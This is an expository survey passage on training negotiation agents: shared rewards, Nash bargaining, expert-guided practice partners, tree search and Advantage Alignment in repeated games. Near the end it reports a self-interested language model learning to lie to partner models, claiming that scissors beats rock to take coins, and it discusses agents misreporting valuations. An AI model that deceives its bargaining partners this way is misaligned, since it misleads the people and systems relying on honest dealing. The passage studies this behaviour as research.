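A shared reward makes agents honest by removing the conflict of interest that made honesty a disadvantage. Bargaining is about that conflict, and maximizing the sum of points does not resolve it. If A values every item in DeepMind's game at 10 and B values every item at 9, the sum is largest when A gets everything and B gets nothing.

In price haggling, the two sides' combined gain doesn't depend on the price they agree on. If a seller would accept as little as 60 for an item and a buyer values it at 100, together they gain 40 at any price in between. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) trained models to sell. For a model with 2.3 billion parameters, training raised the seller's utility per deal from 0.469 to 0.496, but the share of talks that ended in a deal fell from 0.939 to 0.909. A shared reward would have penalised the lost deals without rewarding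 the better prices.

The conflict can also return through the people the agents represent, because a user can gain by lying to the agents even when the agents are honest with each other. In the earlier scenario, there are one book, one hat and three balls, worth 5, 5 and 0 to A's user and 4, 3 and 1 to B's user. The largest sum gives A's user the book and the hat, for 10 points, and B's user the balls, for 3. If B's user instead reports values of 6, 1 and 1, which still make the pool worth 10, the agents give B's user the book as well. By their true values, B's user now gets 7 points and A's user gets 5, so the total falls from 13 to 12.

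Designers can sometimes choose the reward for both sides. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* gives the example of project managers who must share engineering hours and computing power. If one company runs the agents for all its projects, it can reward every agent for the company's total, and it may not care which project gets more. The remaining problem is pooling the agents' private information, which DeepMind's prosocial pairs solved.

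A designer in that position can also build fairness into the shared reward. If two agents trained on the product of the users' points, as in Nash's rule, knew the true values, they would choose the more even split of 5 and 7 in the last example. They would still have no reason to hide information from each other, because both would receive the same reward.

This reply fails when the other agent belongs to someone else. A designer who controls only one side can still train that side to care about the total reward, but in DeepMind's community of agents, those trained this way lost nearly everything to self-interested partners that could recognise them.

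## Joint gains without a shared reward

DeepMind's self-interested agents ignored cheap talk, and Cao and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the agents had no memory of earlier games. An agent could say one thing and propose another without being punished in later games. Cao and colleagues compared this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Players who meet once will betray each other, but players who meet repeatedly can learn to cooperate, because each can punish the other in the next round. Cao and colleagues conjectured that repeated games would similarly make talk easier to trust.

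They did not test the idea, and it applies to some lies better than others. An agent that sees its partner's proposed split afterwards can catch a broken promise by comparing the split with what the partner said. A false claim about valuations is harder to catch, because neither DeepMind's game nor Facebook's reveals them. If the valuations change from game to game, a player could claim to need the books ten times in a row, and its partner could suspect a lie but not confirm it.

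Other researchers have looked for better joint results in single games, by changing how an agent practises or how it plans.

### Asking an expert about unfamiliar moves

Facebook's frozen practice partner often gave in to demands that would have made a person leave. Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, put this down to the partner's lack of experience. When the learning agent tries something that is rare in the human data, the partner has no sensible reply. Their remedy is to keep teaching the partner:

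1. The learner negotiates with the partner and trains on its own points, as in 2017.
2. The program finds the learner's most surprising move in each dialogue, meaning the one to which the partner's network gives the lowest probability.
3. In the 500 dialogues with the most surprising moves, an expert takes over the partner's side and finishes the negotiation.
4. The partner trains on the expert's replies along with the old data, and the learner goes back to practising against it.

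The other agent should now refuse unfair demands that used to work, so the learner has a reason to compromise even though its reward is still its own points.

Kwon and colleagues used Deal or No Deal with hidden valuations. Their agents exchanged five kinds of formal move (propose, insist, agree, disagree and end) instead of English. The expert was also a program, trained to imitate all of Facebook's human dialogues. The other agents were first trained on a deliberately poor selection of repetitive dialogues.

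In tests against the expert, ordinary reinforcement learning produced the largest lead over the partner but the lowest rates of agreement and Pareto optimality. The expert-guided agent kept a large lead and had higher rates of both. But it improved very little on two measures that capture joint gains and even splits more directly.

| System | Games with the largest joint reward | Games with equal scores |
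|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning with regular imitation | 6% | 7% |
| Expert-guided | 4% | 5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3% | 4% |

One set of printed dialogues shows how an agent can do well on Pareto optimality and badly on these measures. The pool held one book, three hats and a ball. The learner valued the book at 3, each hat at 1 and the ball at 4, while the expert valued them at 3, 2 and 1. The agent trained only by reinforcement learning kept demanding everything, and the talks failed. The expert-guided agent took all but one hat, for 9 points to the expert's 2. The agent with regular imitation took the book and the ball, for 7 points to the expert's 6, the largest possible total. The 9-to-2 split is also Pareto optimal, although Kwon and colleagues treat a high rate of Pareto optimal deals as a sign of compromise.

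Kwon and colleagues also tried rewarding Pareto optimality directly. These agents earned their own points plus a bonus of 1 if the deal was Pareto optimal. Another version divided the points by 10, so that the bonus counted as much as a perfect score. Agreement rates rose, but the share of Pareto optimal deals fell. Kwon and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no bonus gives an agent too little to learn from. The bonus also doesn't encourage fairness, since an agent that values every item can take the whole pool and still collect it. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this bonus than against mixed rewards in general. The bonus was also tested only against the simulated expert.

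They tested the main systems with 101 people. The expert-guided agent again fell between the others, scoring higher than the agent with regular imitation and reaching more Pareto optimal deals than the one trained only for reward. Participants rated the expert-guided and regular-imitation agents among the fairest and were most willing to let those two represent them. However, participants outscored every agent on average, including the expert, which suggests that they bargained harder than the people in Facebook's dataset.

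Having the expert annotate the most surprising dialogues seems to help most when the starting data are poor. When the starting dialogues were more varied, the learner did better if the expert annotated randomly chosen dialogues instead.

### Searching over what the partner might want

Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for Deal or No Deal without human dialogues. The valuations were hidden, and the players alternated formal offers, with no chat, for up to ten turns.

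Before each offer, the agent simulates many ways the negotiation could continue and spends more of its simulations on the promising ones. Each simulation starts with a guess at the partner's list of values, made by a network that has learned from earlier games which values tend to lie behind which offers. The agent also estimates the partner's bargaining strategy by checking which strategies would have produced the offers so far. The simulated partner then acts on the same list of values until the end, whereas Facebook's rollouts had no such list.

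Li and colleagues compared the learned guesses with other ways of filling in the partner's values. At first, the learned guesses worked about as well as random ones. After more training games, they worked about as well as the exact probabilities, which require too much computation in most large games.

The agents practised against a growing collection of strategies, which began with one simple strategy for each side. In each round, the program trained a new agent to do well against the current mix of opponents, added it to the collection, worked out how all the strategies fared against each other, and chose a new mix for the next round. Li and colleagues tried 16 rules for choosing the mix, some based on the Nash bargaining solution, and four quantities for the search to maximise. They trained over 100 agents and picked four to play against people, along with a fifth agent that had learned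 by self-play without search.

Two of the chosen agents, Fair and Coop, searched for offers with a high product of both sides' points, the quantity Nash's rule maximises. They are therefore not purely self-interested, but they don't need a partner who shares their goal. The product also protects an agent better than the sum does, because it is zero whenever either side gets nothing.

In the human tests, 129 people played 547 games against the agents and earned extra money for each point. The last row of the table comes from 483 games between people.

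| Opponent | Person's points | Agent's points | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 |
| Coop | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 |
| Self-play without search | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 |
| Second competitive agent | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 |
| First competitive agent | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 |
| Another person | 6.93 | – | 6.93 |

Only the games with Fair came close to the joint results of two people, and the margins of error overlap. Li and colleagues chose Fair because its games against other agents ended most equally. With people, it had the widest gap of all five agents, 1.4 points in the person's favour. Somebody who sent Fair to bargain for them could expect about 6.0 points, while people who bargained for themselves averaged 6.9. But hard bargaining wasn't clearly better for the agent, since the self-play agent earned only half a point more than Fair, which is within the margin of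 error. Its human partners earned 1.5 points less than Fair's did.

It is unclear how much bargaining theory contributed to Fair's success. Li and colleagues give two possible reasons for Fair's adaptability, the product it maximised and the wide variety of strategies it had practised against, but the human tests do not separate them. The Nash bargaining solution also worked well as a rule for choosing practice opponents in Colored Trails, a game where players trade coloured chips. But Li and colleagues chose Fair's opponents with a different rule, so the human tests provide little evidence about using the Nash solution for that purpose.

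Human pairs reached a deal in 482 of their 483 games, compared with about four in five in Facebook's 2017 dataset. Both studies hid the valuations, so that alone can't explain why so many of Facebook's pairs failed. Formal offers leave less room for misunderstanding, and people who earn money for every point have less reason to walk away from a poor deal.

### Generosity that depends on past treatment

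In repeated games, an agent can influence how its partner behaves later. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) introduces a training method that uses this influence. The method assumes that the partner is trying to maximise its own reward and chooses an action more often the more reward it brings. An agent can therefore encourage an action its partner took earlier by making sure that it leads to higher reward for the partner.

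The method changes how much credit the agent's move in round *t* receives during training:

credit = *Aₜ* + β · γ · *Bₜ* · Σ γ^(*t* − *k*) · *Aₖ*

*Aₜ* is the agent's advantage, meaning how much better it does after this move than it expected beforehand. *Bₜ* is the partner's advantage from the same round. The sum over all earlier rounds *k* measures how well the agent has done so far, with recent rounds counting most. γ is a discount factor, and β sets the strength of the extra term. At β = 0, this is ordinary self-interested reinforcement learning.

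Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and the only earlier round went 2 points better than expected for the agent. The agent now gives up an item, losing 1 point while its partner gains 3. The extra term is 0.9 × 3 × (0.9 × 2), or about 4.9. The credit is then 3.9, so training makes the concession more likely. If the earlier round had gone 2 points worse than expected, the credit would be −5.9, so the agent would learn not to make that concession after being treated badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, this training produced agents that played much like tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move.

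*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the same rule for larger groups, with an extra term for each partner. A drawback is that the trainer must know the partner's advantages, and so its rewards, though the finished agent doesn't need this information. Duque and colleagues also prove that the extra term disappears at equilibrium, when neither agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. This keeps cooperation stable, but it also means that the term can't move two agents out of an equilibrium in which both grab everything.

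In their version of DeepMind's negotiation game, Duque and colleagues showed each agent the other's values. Their method uses the partner's reward in training, and they thought hiding the values would give it an unfair edge over the methods they compared it with. They also removed the messages and the option to refuse. In each round, both agents simultaneously claim an amount from 0 to 5 of every item, and the program scales the claims down if they total more than 5. If an item is worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other, and both claim all of it, they get 2.5 and 0.5 points. If the second agent claimed nothing, they would get 5 points between them.

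Agents trained on their own points by an ordinary method learned to claim everything. Agents trained on the summed reward cooperated with each other, but self-interested agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with copies of themselves and resisted exploitation by an agent that always claimed everything. Training was unstable, and Duque and colleagues selected the version of each agent with the best return instead of the last one. The values were public, so the experiment tested whether agents would stop claiming everything, not whether they could find out what a partner wanted.

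### A repeated game with private hands

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used Advantage Alignment to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen language model in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. One of their games, Split No-Comm, resembles the game by Duque and colleagues. The other, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and free conversation.

| Game | Valuations | Communication | Can talks fail? | Rounds with one partner |
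|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues | hidden | formal moves | yes | 1 |
| Li and colleagues | hidden | formal offers | yes | 1 |
| Duque and colleagues | shown | none | no | 16 in tests |
| Split No-Comm | shown | none | no | 10 |
| Trust-and-Split | hidden until the round ends | free text | no | 10 |

In Trust-and-Split, each player privately receives a different hand of rock, paper or scissors. The players divide ten coins, which are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. Neither can tell from its own hand who has won. Each sends one message, then both submit claims at the same time. If the claims total more than ten, the program divides the coins in proportion to them. It then reveals the hands and the claims before the next round.

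This is close to the situation Cao and colleagues had in mind, and the threat of punishment is strong here. A player with the losing hand can lie, take all the coins and gain 10 points, while its partner loses 100. If the partner responds by claiming every coin in the next round, the liar loses 25 points on average. Repetition also makes the efficient split fairer. That split gives one player 100 points and the other nothing, but each player wins about half the hands, so the totals even out.

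The table shows average points per round. The last two columns come from games against agents trained only on their own points.

| Trained with | With a copy of itself | Against self-interested agents | What those agents scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The first row shows that repeated play was not enough. The self-interested agents had all the conditions needed to punish lies, yet they scored the same as two players who always claim everything. They reported their hands honestly, but this made no difference because each claimed all the coins anyway. Cao and colleagues had expected punishment to make messages believable, but these agents had no reason to act on messages that were already true.

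Advantage Alignment supplied that reason in most runs. The agents learned to claim nearly everything with a winning hand and almost nothing with a losing one. They could do this only by using the messages, because a pair that learned nothing from them could average no more than about 28 points. When Piche and colleagues removed the extra term from the training rule, the score fell to 29.0. Honest reporting may owe less to this training, since the language model probably learned it in its earlier training as an assistant, whereas DeepMind's agents started without that habit.

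In two of the eight runs behind the 41.6 average, the agents ended up claiming everything. If those two runs scored 27.5 each, the other six averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. The results were similar in Split No-Comm. Agents there scored 109.8 with copies of themselves, about 86% of the possible total, while agents that always claimed everything scored 82.5.

Agents trained this way still favored their own reward. When paired with partners trained on the summed reward, they scored 44.9 and their partners scored 37.1. They cooperated fully only with partners that would punish them for claiming too much.

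Piche and colleagues also trained self-interested agents against fixed partners. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model released by OpenAI in 2025, the learner found a way to lie even when the hands were already known. It claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, and so did GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. Both were running with low reasoning effort, so the result is weak evidence about stronger models, but it does show that punishment protects a partner only if it notices the lie. When the fixed partner was an Advantage Alignment agent, the self-interested learner could not exploit it and learned to cooperate.

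That result matters when the other agent belongs to someone else, because an agent that retaliates, unlike DeepMind's prosocial agents, can make cooperation the best choice for a selfish partner. But Trust-and-Split is easier than Deal or No Deal. It has one type of item, no walkouts, and only one private fact, which the program reveals after every round. The method has worked only with Qwen models so far. Piche and colleagues tried it with the same settings on Olmo 3, another 7-billion-parameter model, and all three runs broke down into malformed output.
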